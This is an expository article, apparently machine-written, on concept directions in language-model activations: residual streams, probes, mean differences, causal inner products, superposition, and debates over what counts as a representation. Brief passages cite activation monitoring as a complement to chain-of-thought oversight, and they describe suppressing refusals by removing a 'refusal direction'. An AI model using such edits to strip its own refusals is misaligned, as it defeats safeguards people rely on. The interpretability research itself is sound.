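# Concept directions in language model activations: the evidence and the rival explanations

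## Activations, vectors and what it means to read a concept

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To get these probabilities, the network first computes a long list of numbers, or vector, at each layer for each position in the text. Researchers call these vectors activations, and the network computes new ones for each new text. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can copy the activations, but the numbers have no labels. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what they represent and how the model computes with them.

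Much of that work starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts (the colour red, the French language, a spider) as directions in their activations. If the claim holds, a researcher with the direction for "spider" can compute a single number from an activation to tell whether the concept is present and how strongly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

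Reading activations matters in practice because people who oversee AI systems mostly have only the model's text to go on, including the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before an answer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they grow more capable, and names activations as another place to look. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tried monitoring activations in small models, some of which did their intermediate steps in vectors and wrote no chain of thought. They wanted to detect when a hint in the question had changed the answer. A classifier trained on the activations at the answer was the most consistent detector across tasks and kinds of model.

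### One prompt, from tokens to answer

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper that Anthropic published in July 2026, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The right continuation is "8". Nearly all current language models are transformers, which get from this prompt to an answer by a fixed series of steps.

First a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, the entries of the model's vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word may break into several. The prompt has eleven words, and we can treat each as one token. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At this stage the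 vector for "webs" is the same one the model would look up in a sentence about ducks' feet, so it doesn't yet reflect the spinning mentioned in the prompt.

The eleven vectors now pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 of them, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector at "webs" can take in something from the vectors at "animal" and "spins". It works in one direction only, from earlier positions to later ones. The second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position by itself and transforms what is already there; researchers have often traced the recall of facts to it, as Barez and colleagues report. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update of the same length and adds it on. With *h* for the vectors that enter a layer:

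*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

and *h*″ goes on to the next layer. This running sum is the residual stream: the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the vector at a given position equals the original embedding plus every update that any layer has written there.

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, whatever it writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. An observer can therefore still read a result many layers after the last computation that used it.

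The model normalises the vector, essentially rescaling it to a standard size, before each part of a layer reads the stream and once more at the very end. Doubling every number in the final vector would therefore not change the output, which depends on the direction of that vector rather than its length.

The model then multiplies the normalised final vector by the unembedding matrix, a fixed table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token, called a logit. To predict the word that follows the prompt, the model uses only the vector at the last position, the one above "is", in this step. Anything it has computed about webs and legs can affect the answer only if it has reached that position by then.

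The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

probability of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "8", "6" and "the", with scores of 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Because its score is two points higher, "8" is more than seven times as likely as "6".

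### Dot product, projection and cosine similarity

Each row of the unembedding matrix corresponds to one token and has as many numbers as the activation. The token's score is the dot product of its row and the activation, which is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Nearly every method for reading concepts uses the dot product or a similar operation, so it helps to calculate one by hand.

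Let the activation be *h* = (2, 1, 2), three numbers where a real model would have thousands. Let the direction for "spider" be *s* = (2, 2, 1) and the direction for "ant" be *a* = (0, 3, 4). All three are invented. The dot products are

*h* · *s* = 2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 8

*h* · *a* = 2×0 + 1×3 + 2×4 = 11

"Ant" has the larger dot product, but the dot product grows with the length of the direction, and the two directions differ in length. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 5 for *a* and 3 for both *s* and *h*. Dividing the dot product by the length of the direction gives the projection, the distance that *h* reaches along that direction. Dividing the projection by the length of *h* gives the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for identical ones.

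| Direction | Dot product with *h* | Length of direction | Projection of *h* | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "spider" (2, 2, 1) | 8 | 3 | 2.67 | 0.89 |
| "ant" (0, 3, 4) | 11 | 5 | 2.20 | 0.73 |

Now "spider" scores highest, although the activation is the same and only the type of score has changed. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures the presence of a concept sometimes by the dot product and sometimes by the cosine. The model's output step uses dot products. The final normalisation evens out the length of the activation but doesn't change the rows of the unembedding matrix, so a token with a long row can get a high score even when the activation points only roughly in that row's direction.

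Researchers look for a direction, rather than a single number that goes up whenever spiders are involved, partly because layers can easily use information stored that way. Elhage and colleagues point out that a layer takes its input from the residual stream through a linear map, a set of dot products with fixed weights, so anything stored along a direction is available to the next layer in one step. They also point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and all the matrices that interact with it, would not change the model's behaviour. The rotation would change the individual numbers but preserve the dot products, so there is no particular reason to expect the 1,507th number of an activation to mean anything by itself.

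### Is "spider" somewhere in between?

A person who answers the question about legs first works out that the animal is a spider and then remembers how many legs spiders have. Researchers call such questions two-hop. The transformer could work in a similar way. Attention would bring "animal" and "spins" together at the position of "webs", where an MLP would add something that stands for a spider. A later layer would carry this to the last position, and another MLP would turn "spider" and "legs" into "8".

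The correct answer does not show that the model went through "spider" to reach it. Training on enough text about webs and eight-legged creatures might have left the model with a direct association from "spins webs" and "legs" to "8". Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations. The difference would show up on other questions, such as what the animal eats. A model that goes through "spider" can use the same intermediate result to answer, but a direct association with "8" would not help.

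"Spider" makes a good test because it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but a model that reasons in two hops must work it out to answer. Finding "legs" in the activations would prove little, since the word is in the prompt and may just remain from the embedding. Finding "8" near the last layer would prove just as little, because the model is about to produce it. Neither explanation applies to a trace of "spider", though it could still be a mere association that "web" triggers in any context, whatever the question.

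A single run of Gemma on this prompt yields 374 vectors, one after each of the 34 layers at each of the eleven positions. An observer could compute the cosine between each vector and a "spider" direction, or apply a lens, a fixed map that turns an activation into scores over the vocabulary and so into a list of words. With so many vectors to check, some matches will occur by chance, and a word that fits the expected story looks more convincing than it should. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, makes this point about the spider prompt, where the list is persuasive partly "because we already know the intended answer". The article asks anyone who claims to have found a concept inside a model for a way to identify and interpret it, evidence that it plays a causal part in the answer, and evidence that the model uses the same representation across different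 contexts.

### Observing and intervening

Suppose a researcher runs a thousand questions about animals and finds that the "spider" score is high whenever the question is about a spider. The concept is then decodable, meaning that an observer can recover it from the activations. This doesn't show whether the model also uses the concept, meaning that later layers read that direction and compute the answer from it. The words "spins webs" in a question could produce the high "spider" score and the answer "8" by separate routes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a concept that is decodable but not used to a scoreboard, which tracks a game accurately but doesn't influence it.

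To test whether the "spider" direction affects the model's answer, a researcher stops the model at some layer, alters the activation along that direction only, and lets the later layers run on the altered vector. The prompt and weights stay the same, and the later layers compute the answer only from the vectors they receive, so any change in the answer must come from the edit. Passive observation can't establish this effect, because in ordinary runs the activation along the direction and the answer always vary together with the prompt. When Anthropic's researchers exchanged "spider" for "ant" in this way, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "6".

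A classifier can sometimes decode information from activations that the model does not use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined transformers that count the objects in an image. In the last layer, a classifier could read the count accurately from the positions that cover the objects, yet replacing those activations with others no longer affected the model's answer. One would expect this if old results remain in the residual stream. In the middle layers, replacing the activations changed the answer even though the classifiers recovered little of the count from them. So a failure to decode something at a position is weak evidence that the position does not matter.

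*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measures the gap between what a probe can read from a language model's activations and what the model uses. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, and this one separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The paper breaks the probe down into components called features and ranks them in two ways, by how closely they align with the probe and by how sensitive the model's behaviour is to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe had found something the model uses, but a good part of what it measured had little to do with how the model reached its answers.

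Interventions also have problems, and the small example above shows one. To remove "spider" from *h* = (2, 1, 2), subtract the part of *h* that lies along *s*, which is 8/9 of *s*. This leaves roughly (0.22, −0.78, 1.11), whose dot product with *s* is zero. But the dot product with *a* has dropped from 11 to about 2.1, because the two directions overlap and the edit has removed most of the "ant" component too. If the model's answer now changes, either concept could be responsible. An edit can also push an activation to values that never occur in ordinary use, where the model's behaviour is weak evidence of how it normally works. And when an edit changes nothing, the model may hold the same information at another position or along another direction. For this last reason, Barez and colleagues are cautious even about successful edits. Researchers have found a direction that steers models towards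 or away from refusing a request, but those models may also encode refusal in other forms.

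## What a concept direction is

Researchers noticed that the differences between vectors could carry meaning before transformers existed. In 2013 Mikolov, Yih and Zweig studied the vectors that a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model, had learned for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "king" from "queen". So a single vector seemed to stand for the change from male to female, and adding it to "king" led to somewhere near "queen":

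queen ≈ king + *v*(male→female)

This soon became a standard test. To solve "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?", a researcher computes *b* − *a* + *c* and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reportedly got 75% of such analogies right, but less than 30% on a larger benchmark called BATS. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) takes this as an early sign that linear structure depends on the vectors, the relations and the test words.

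The linear representation hypothesis took its present form in 2022. By December 2025, Lee and colleagues had counted 612 papers that used the term, 447 of them from 2025.

### Measuring a concept and steering by it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that people mean at least three things by "linear". One is that "king" and "queen" differ in the same direction as "man" and "woman". Another is that a linear function of the activation measures the concept. A third is that adding a vector to the activation changes the concept without changing others. Connecting these meanings requires an argument, because a direction that detects French perfectly might be useless for making a model write French.

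The paper defines a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same, such as the gender of the person in a sentence or the language of the text. A counterfactual pair is two words that differ only in that respect, like "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and language (English or French) are separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

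On the output side of the model, a concept has a direction *u* if, for every counterfactual pair, the difference between the two rows of the unembedding matrix is a positive multiple of *u*. The link to measurement then follows from the softmax function. Its denominator is the same for every word and cancels when we divide one probability by another, so for a final activation *h*:

log (P("queen") / P("king")) = *h* · (row of "queen" − row of "king") = α (*h* · *u*)

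The positive number α may differ between "king"/"queen" and "roi"/"reine", but *u* is the same for both. The dot product with *u* therefore measures how strongly the model favours the female word in any pair. A probe trained on labelled texts could give a different direction. For example, if the French texts were mostly about men, the direction from a probe for French might include some maleness, whereas one from word pairs that differ only in language would not.

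On the input side, Park and colleagues compare pairs of prompts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The prompts in a pair must differ in the probabilities they give for gender, but not for any concept separable from it. If the final activations of all such pairs differ in a common direction *s*, adding *s* steers the model by raising the odds of "queen" over "king", because *s* · *u* is positive when *u* is the output-side direction for gender. Adding *s* doesn't affect the odds of French over English, because *s* is perpendicular to the output-side direction for language.

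A concept thus has one direction for reading, *u*, and one for steering, *s*. To relate them, Park and colleagues first had to choose how to measure angles, because training doesn't determine this. Suppose the output-side directions are (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for language, and the final activation is (2, 1). The dot products are 2 and 3. If we change the directions to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the activation to (2, 3), the dot products are still 2 and 3. If we convert the whole unembedding matrix in the same way, the model's probabilities also stay the same. But the cosine similarity between the gender and language directions drops from 0.71 to 0. Unlike the rotations that Elhage and colleagues describe, this change of coordinates doesn't preserve angles. Training depends only on the model's probabilities, so it favors neither version.

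Park and colleagues resolve this by choosing a different inner product, a generalised dot product that fixes what counts as perpendicular. They call an inner product causal if it makes all causally separable concepts perpendicular. To find one, they assume that in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, separable concepts are statistically independent: learning that the word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to the formula

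⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *v*

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, a table of how much the rows vary in each direction. The inverse Σ⁻¹ shrinks directions in which the rows vary a lot and stretches the others. Under this inner product the two directions become one, and in ordinary coordinates *s* = Σ⁻¹*u*. A researcher can therefore compute a steering vector from word pairs alone, without having to find prompts that differ in nothing but gender. The formula isn't the only one that fits, however. The theorem leaves one scaling factor free per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principle for doing so.

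They tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, with 27 concepts that included verb forms, gender, capital cities and pairs of languages. For each concept, they averaged the differences over all word pairs but one and checked whether the remaining pair pointed the same way. The pairs lined up far better than random words did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. The direction from French to Spanish words also separated random passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, which the gender direction could not do.

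To test steering, they gave the model "Long live the" and added increasing amounts of the gender vector to the final activation. "Queen" overtook "king" as the most likely next word, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. Arithmetic nearly guarantees this result, since only the unembedding step remains after the edit. The odds of "King" over "king" hardly moved, which is more informative because, under the theory, changing gender should not affect capitalisation.

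### The test against randomised matrices

Most of the 27 concept directions were also nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, as the theory requires. But in high dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 numbers per activation, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.016 in size. Lee and colleagues cite work by Golechha and others showing that rescaling by Σ can also make random vectors nearly perpendicular, whether or not they represent separable concepts. Near-perpendicular directions are therefore weak evidence that the causal inner product has captured anything about meaning.

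In May 2026, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal ran a more demanding test in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*. They reasoned that if the causal inner product describes how models organise concepts, it should help map a concept direction from one language to another. The usual method finds the rotation that best maps one language's vectors onto the other's. They rescaled both sets of vectors by Σ before finding the rotation, then measured the cosine similarity between the mapped direction and the concept's actual direction in the second language.

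For comparison, they built fake versions of Σ. A covariance matrix consists of perpendicular directions and the amount of variance along each, called its spectrum. The fakes kept the true spectrum but had random directions. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the real matrices beat plain rotation 50.3% of the time and the fakes did so 51.0% of the time, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.95). So the directions that are supposed to carry the semantic information contributed nothing measurable. This result is about transport between languages and does not test Park and colleagues' finding that the causal inner product relates reading to steering within one language.

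Acharya and colleagues also found that concept directions from activations lie mostly where the unembedding rows vary little, while directions from the rows tend towards high variance. The two directions can therefore differ considerably even for the same concept. Park and colleagues' formula would produce this kind of shift, because Σ⁻¹ stretches the low-variance directions, but we can't tell from the pattern alone whether the shift is the size the formula requires.

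### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but a language model presumably needs to represent many more concepts than that. If the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, far more will fit. Researchers call this way of storing concepts superposition. It works because a given text involves only a small fraction of all possible concepts.

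Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out in February 2026 how many concepts could fit. They write the activation as a sum in which each concept *i* has a strength *z*ᵢ and a direction *a*ᵢ:

*h* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*a*ₘ

To read concept *i*, we take the dot product of *h* with a probe vector *b*ᵢ. The result contains *z*ᵢ plus a contribution *z*ⱼ(*b*ᵢ · *a*ⱼ) from every other active concept *j*. The paper calls these contributions interference. Suppose that at most ten concepts are active, none has a strength above 1, and we can tolerate an error of 0.2. Then overlaps *b*ᵢ · *a*ⱼ smaller than 0.02 keep the error within that limit, even if all the contributions add up in the same direction.

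For *m* concepts of which at most *k* are active at once, Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough. They also prove that any scheme with linear reading needs nearly that many, on the order of (*k*² / log *k*) log(*m*/*k*). With *k* fixed, doubling the dimensions roughly squares the number of concepts that fit, because *m* appears only inside a logarithm. Doubling *k* requires about four times the dimensions. A more elaborate, non-linear method would need only about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions. The bounds hold up to unspecified constants, so they don't give a number for any particular model. They show that superposition can work on a large scale, but evidence that trained models use it has to come from experiments.

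The paper also separates two claims that are often combined in the hypothesis. The first, linear representation, is that the activation is a sum of concept directions. The second, linear accessibility, is that a dot product is enough to read each concept back out. Even when both hold, the best vector for reading a concept may differ from the concept's own direction. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The vector (1, −1) reads "cat" without interference from "happy", since its dot product with (1, 0) is 1 and with (1, 1) is 0. Likewise, (0, 1) reads "happy" without interference from "cat". Each reading vector must be nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' directions, but the concept directions themselves can overlap a great deal.

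### Why training might favour directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argue that training a model to predict the next token pushes it towards arranging concepts linearly, whatever its architecture. They treat text as produced by a set of yes-or-no concepts. A prompt such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines some of these concepts, such as royalty, and the next token determines the rest, such as gender.

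Suppose first that the odds of male against female do not depend on the other concepts, and that the model has learned these odds correctly. By the softmax calculation above, the log odds equal the dot product of the activation with the difference between two rows. For any activation from a prompt that leaves gender open, this dot product must then be the same for all gender pairs, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The row differences are therefore the same vector for every pair, except for components orthogonal to all those activations.

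Real odds are rarely so regular, so Jiang and colleagues add a second argument, about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps. When a prompt settles gender, the model has to push the probability of the wrong word towards zero, which takes ever larger dot products. Each word pair in effect becomes a classifier that separates "male" prompts from "female" ones. Earlier work showed that gradient descent on such problems turns a classifier towards the direction with the widest margin between the two groups. Every gender pair separates the same two groups, so all of them converge on the same direction. The proof covers a simplified version of one part of training, with the activations fixed. Jiang and colleagues also prove that when the activations are trained too, the input-side and output-side directions align, given suitable starting values.

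In simulations with three to seven concepts, the row differences for one concept had average cosine similarities of 0.97 or more, even though the dependencies between concepts were randomly generated. The effect was much weaker in LLaMA-2. The difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentence aligned better with the corresponding word pairs than with unrelated ones, but far from perfectly. Jiang and colleagues attribute the imperfect alignment to the complexity of natural language and to concepts that may need more than one dimension. Their theory also assumes that every combination of concepts has its own token, which is not true of real vocabularies.

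Training seems to favour linear structure more in some cases than in others. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Merullo and others examined two open models, GPT-J and OLMo. A linear map could take the models' activations from a country to its capital, but not from a company to its chief executive. This difference correlated with how often the paired names occurred together in the training data.

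### When does a direction represent something?

In a hypothetical model, the activation along one direction at layer 20 is 1 whenever the text is about a spider and 0 otherwise. But no later layer uses this direction, and setting the activation along it to any value leaves every output unchanged. Does the model represent spiders along this direction?

Much of machine learning calls any internal state a representation if it carries information about the input. Philosophers usually require more. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age even though the tree has no system that treats them as information about its age. Information in this sense is also symmetric, so fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire.

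Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for representation. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. The imaginary direction meets the first criterion perfectly but fails the second by construction. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a similar example. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody relies on that information when using the map.

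The third criterion, that a state can be wrong about its input, needs more explanation. In Harding's example, a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. This explains the mistake only if an internal state can be wrong about a word. Correlation alone doesn't allow for such errors, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem shows. Suppose our direction also reads 1 for a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders that spins no web. We could call this a false signal for "spider" or a correct signal for "spider or harvestman". If later layers used the direction to answer whether the animal spins webs, their wrong answers would favour the first description. If no later layer used it, both descriptions would fit equally well. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise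 holds that what a state represents depends partly on the systems that use it.

A researcher could still call it an error by stipulating a task, such as detecting spiders. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe a similar move in neuroscience. If a brain region responds to electrical outlets as it does to faces, one can call the response a mistake by assuming that the region's function is to recognise people. They distinguish three conceptions of representation: information, usable information and information in use. Our direction counts as a representation under the first two, because a simple dot product recovers the concept, but not under the third. They don't consider any of the three correct for all purposes.

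Yetman does not accept the misrepresentation criterion, pointing out that someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, while a map that is correct only about highways will serve a driver who stays on them. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine success or failure. Yetman asks instead that the information be available to the system, enable robust behaviour related to the concept, and play a causal role in that behaviour. The imaginary direction fails these conditions too. Neither Yetman nor Harding calls their conditions strictly necessary, but on either account the direction could not help explain anything the model does.

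The spider concept is therefore decodable, but the model does not use it. Someone monitoring the model could still use the direction as a detector as long as the correlation lasts. But the detector is already perfectly accurate, so improving the decoding could not show that the model does not use the direction.

### What the hypothesis leaves unspecified

In their September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues doubt that the linear representation hypothesis, as usually stated, is a hypothesis at all. If it means that models represent all concepts as single directions, it is false, since models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance. The weaker reading, that models represent some concepts this way, is almost impossible to refute because any counterexample can be dismissed as a concept the claim doesn't cover.

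Under one proposal, each claim of linear representation covers a single concept and specifies the model, the location in it, the definition of the concept, and the set of texts. The concept is linearly represented at that location if some linear function of the activations there predicts the concept's labels on those texts with an average error below a stated tolerance. The further claim that the model uses the representation requires evidence that a specified intervention changes the output in the corresponding way.

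Whether a linear probe can find a concept may depend on how the concept is defined. Researchers trained a small transformer on records of the board game Othello and tried to read the state of the board from its activations. Linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, which suggested that the model stored the board in a non-linear form. But probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99% accuracy at the fourth layer, because the model represented the board relative to the player whose turn it was.

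The layer matters because most of the theory applies only to the last one. Park and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both reason from the final activation and the unembedding matrix, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure and the most effective steering in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem and warn against using the theorems to justify linear methods at earlier layers.

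In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, published the same month, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) criticize the word "direction" for covering several mathematical objects. They ask which changes of coordinates leave a claim true. In the small example above, the change that turned the language direction from (1, 1) into (0, 1) turned the activation from (2, 1) into (2, 3). A steering vector is a difference between activations, so it changes as activations do. A probe changes the opposite way, which keeps its dot products with the activations the same. A computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length, and researchers often compare them by cosine similarity or use a probe as a steering vector. Both practices assume a particular way of measuring angles, and the second also assumes a way of measuring lengths. Yao and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a family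 of claims that differ in what they count as the same representation.

The meaning of "direction" shifts within the study of refusal by Arditi and others. They computed a single vector from the difference between average activations. To induce refusals, they added this vector at full length, so its length affected the outcome. They suppressed refusals by removing the component of the activations along the vector, which depends only on the vector's direction. Both edits worked, and they reported both as evidence for one refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept each result but think the combined conclusion is stronger than either edit establishes.

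Yao and colleagues agree that a trained model's angles and lengths are facts about that particular model. But if another set of weights computes exactly the same function with different angles, those angles are facts about the weights rather than the function. To claim anything more general, a researcher would have to show that the geometry stays stable when the model is retrained from different random starting points.

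## Finding directions from data: probes, mean differences and learned dictionaries

At the last layer, researchers can compute a concept direction from the rows of the unembedding matrix, as Park and colleagues did. Earlier layers don't feed directly into that matrix, so researchers usually estimate directions there from examples. They run the model on many texts, record the activation at one layer and one token position in each, and compare the activations from texts that involve the concept with those from texts that don't.

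### Fitting a probe

The usual probe for a yes-or-no concept is logistic regression, which converts an activation *h* into a probability that the concept is present:

*p*(*h*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

The vector *w* has one weight for each number in the activation, and *b* sets the threshold. The activations with a probability of exactly 50% form a flat boundary, and *w* is perpendicular to it and points to the side where the concept is present.

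Training adjusts *w* and *b* in small steps to reduce

loss = −Σ [*y* log *p*(*h*) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*(*h*))] + λ‖*w*‖²

where *y* is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others. The sum runs over the training texts and becomes large when the probe is confidently wrong. The last term is a penalty on large weights, which researchers call regularisation. The researcher then checks the probe on new texts and keeps *w* as the direction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical recipe, with λ = 10 and every number in the activations first rescaled to mean zero and variance one.

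To predict a quantity, such as a date, researchers use ridge regression instead. It estimates the quantity as *w* · *h* + *b* and minimises the squared errors plus the same penalty.

The penalty can decide which direction comes out. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analysed ridge regression along the principal directions of the activations, a set of perpendicular axes along which the activations vary without correlation. With *n* training examples, the weight on each axis is

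weight = covariance with the target / (variance along the axis + λ/*n*)

Suppose we have 100 examples and a target with variance 1. Without a penalty, an axis with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the target gets a weight of 0.5. Another axis has a variance of only 0.0001 and is unrelated to the target. Its covariance with the target will typically be about 0.001 by chance, and dividing by the tiny variance gives a weight of 10. With a penalty of λ = 10, the two weights become 0.45 and 0.01.

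Emneby and colleagues saw this effect when they fitted probes for the birth years of 8,000 people in Llama-2-7B. The probe without a penalty had a squared error of 0.07, against 0.25 for one with λ = 10,000, but they measured the fit on the same people they used for training, which favours the unpenalised probe. They then copied one person's value along each direction into another person's activation. Copying along the penalised direction roughly halved the gap between the model's answer and the first person's birth decade, while copying along the unpenalised direction did not reduce it.

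### Subtracting the averages

The second method needs no training. The researcher averages the activations of the texts with the concept, averages those of the texts without it, and subtracts:

*d* = μ₊ − μ₋

The score is then the dot product with *d*. If the texts come in matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the texts in each pair share.

The earlier example of "cat" and "happy" shows why the two methods can disagree. "Cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (1, 1). We want the direction for "cat" and have one text of each kind:

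| Text about | Activation | Cat? | Score along mean difference (1, 0) | Score along probe (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a sad dog | (0, 0) | no | 0 | 0 |
| a happy dog | (1, 1) | no | 1 | 0 |
| a sad cat | (1, 0) | yes | 1 | 1 |
| a happy cat | (2, 1) | yes | 2 | 1 |

The dog texts average (0.5, 0.5) and the cat texts (1.5, 0.5), so the mean difference is (1, 0), which is the direction of "cat". But the happy dog and the sad cat have the same score along this direction, so no threshold on that score can separate cats from dogs. Logistic regression with a very small penalty approaches the direction with the widest margin between the groups, which is (1, −1). This direction classifies all four texts correctly because it cancels the effect of happiness. However, it is 45 degrees away from "cat", and adding (1, −1) to an activation would add two units of "cat" and remove one of "happy".

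In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used this kind of case to argue for using mean differences to find a direction for true statements. They also proved that multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the groups gives the logistic-regression direction, given unlimited data and the same covariance in both groups. We can also go back from the probe to the mean difference. In the example, multiplying the probe's direction, (1, −1), by the covariance matrix of all four activations gives (0.25, 0), which points along "cat" again. A very strong penalty also turns the probe towards the direction of covariance with the label, which is the mean difference when the label is yes-or-no.

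The mean difference, however, can also pick up concepts that are correlated with the target concept. Suppose three quarters of the cat texts but only a quarter of the dog texts are happy. The mean difference is then (1.5, 0.5), which is "cat" plus half of "happy". The widest-margin direction is still (1, −1), because the same four activations occur and only their frequencies have changed.

In real models, a probe's weights and the mean difference can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. Multiplying the probe weights by the covariance matrix brought them close to the mean difference, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99. The cosine similarity between the original and multiplied weights was only 0.30 in one model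 and 0.23 in the other.

Mean differences also seem to depend less on the choice of examples. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) splits the topics of its texts in half in twenty different ways and compares the directions found from each half. In one model, the agreement for English was 0.79 for mean differences and 0.33 for probe weights. For Yoruba it was 0.21 and 0.12, so neither method found a stable direction. The comparison somewhat favours mean differences, because it uses the layers where the mean-difference directions agreed best.

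### The argument from decoding

Researchers often treat a successful probe as evidence about the model. The argument goes as follows:

1. A simple probe recovers concept C from the activations on new examples.
2. A simple probe adds little computation of its own.
3. So the information about C was already laid out linearly in the model.

A probe must be tested on new examples because one with thousands of weights can memorise its training set. It must also be simple, to rule out that the probe computes C itself. A linear probe computes a single dot product, but a probe with a hidden layer can combine the activations in more complicated ways, and might work out C when they contain only the information needed to compute it.

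Even a linear probe contributes something to the result, because its weights are learned from the labels. The conclusion is also modest, since it would hold even if the input words revealed C and the model merely passed them along, or if no later layer used the direction.

### Place and time

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models the names of places, people, works and news events, and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. They trained ridge probes on these activations to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, and tested the probes on names outside the training set. The scores below are *R*², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. *R*² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

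| Names | Number | Llama-2-7B, linear | Llama-2-70B, linear | Llama-2-70B, non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

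The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Non-linear probes did hardly any better than linear ones, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as strong evidence that the representation is linear.

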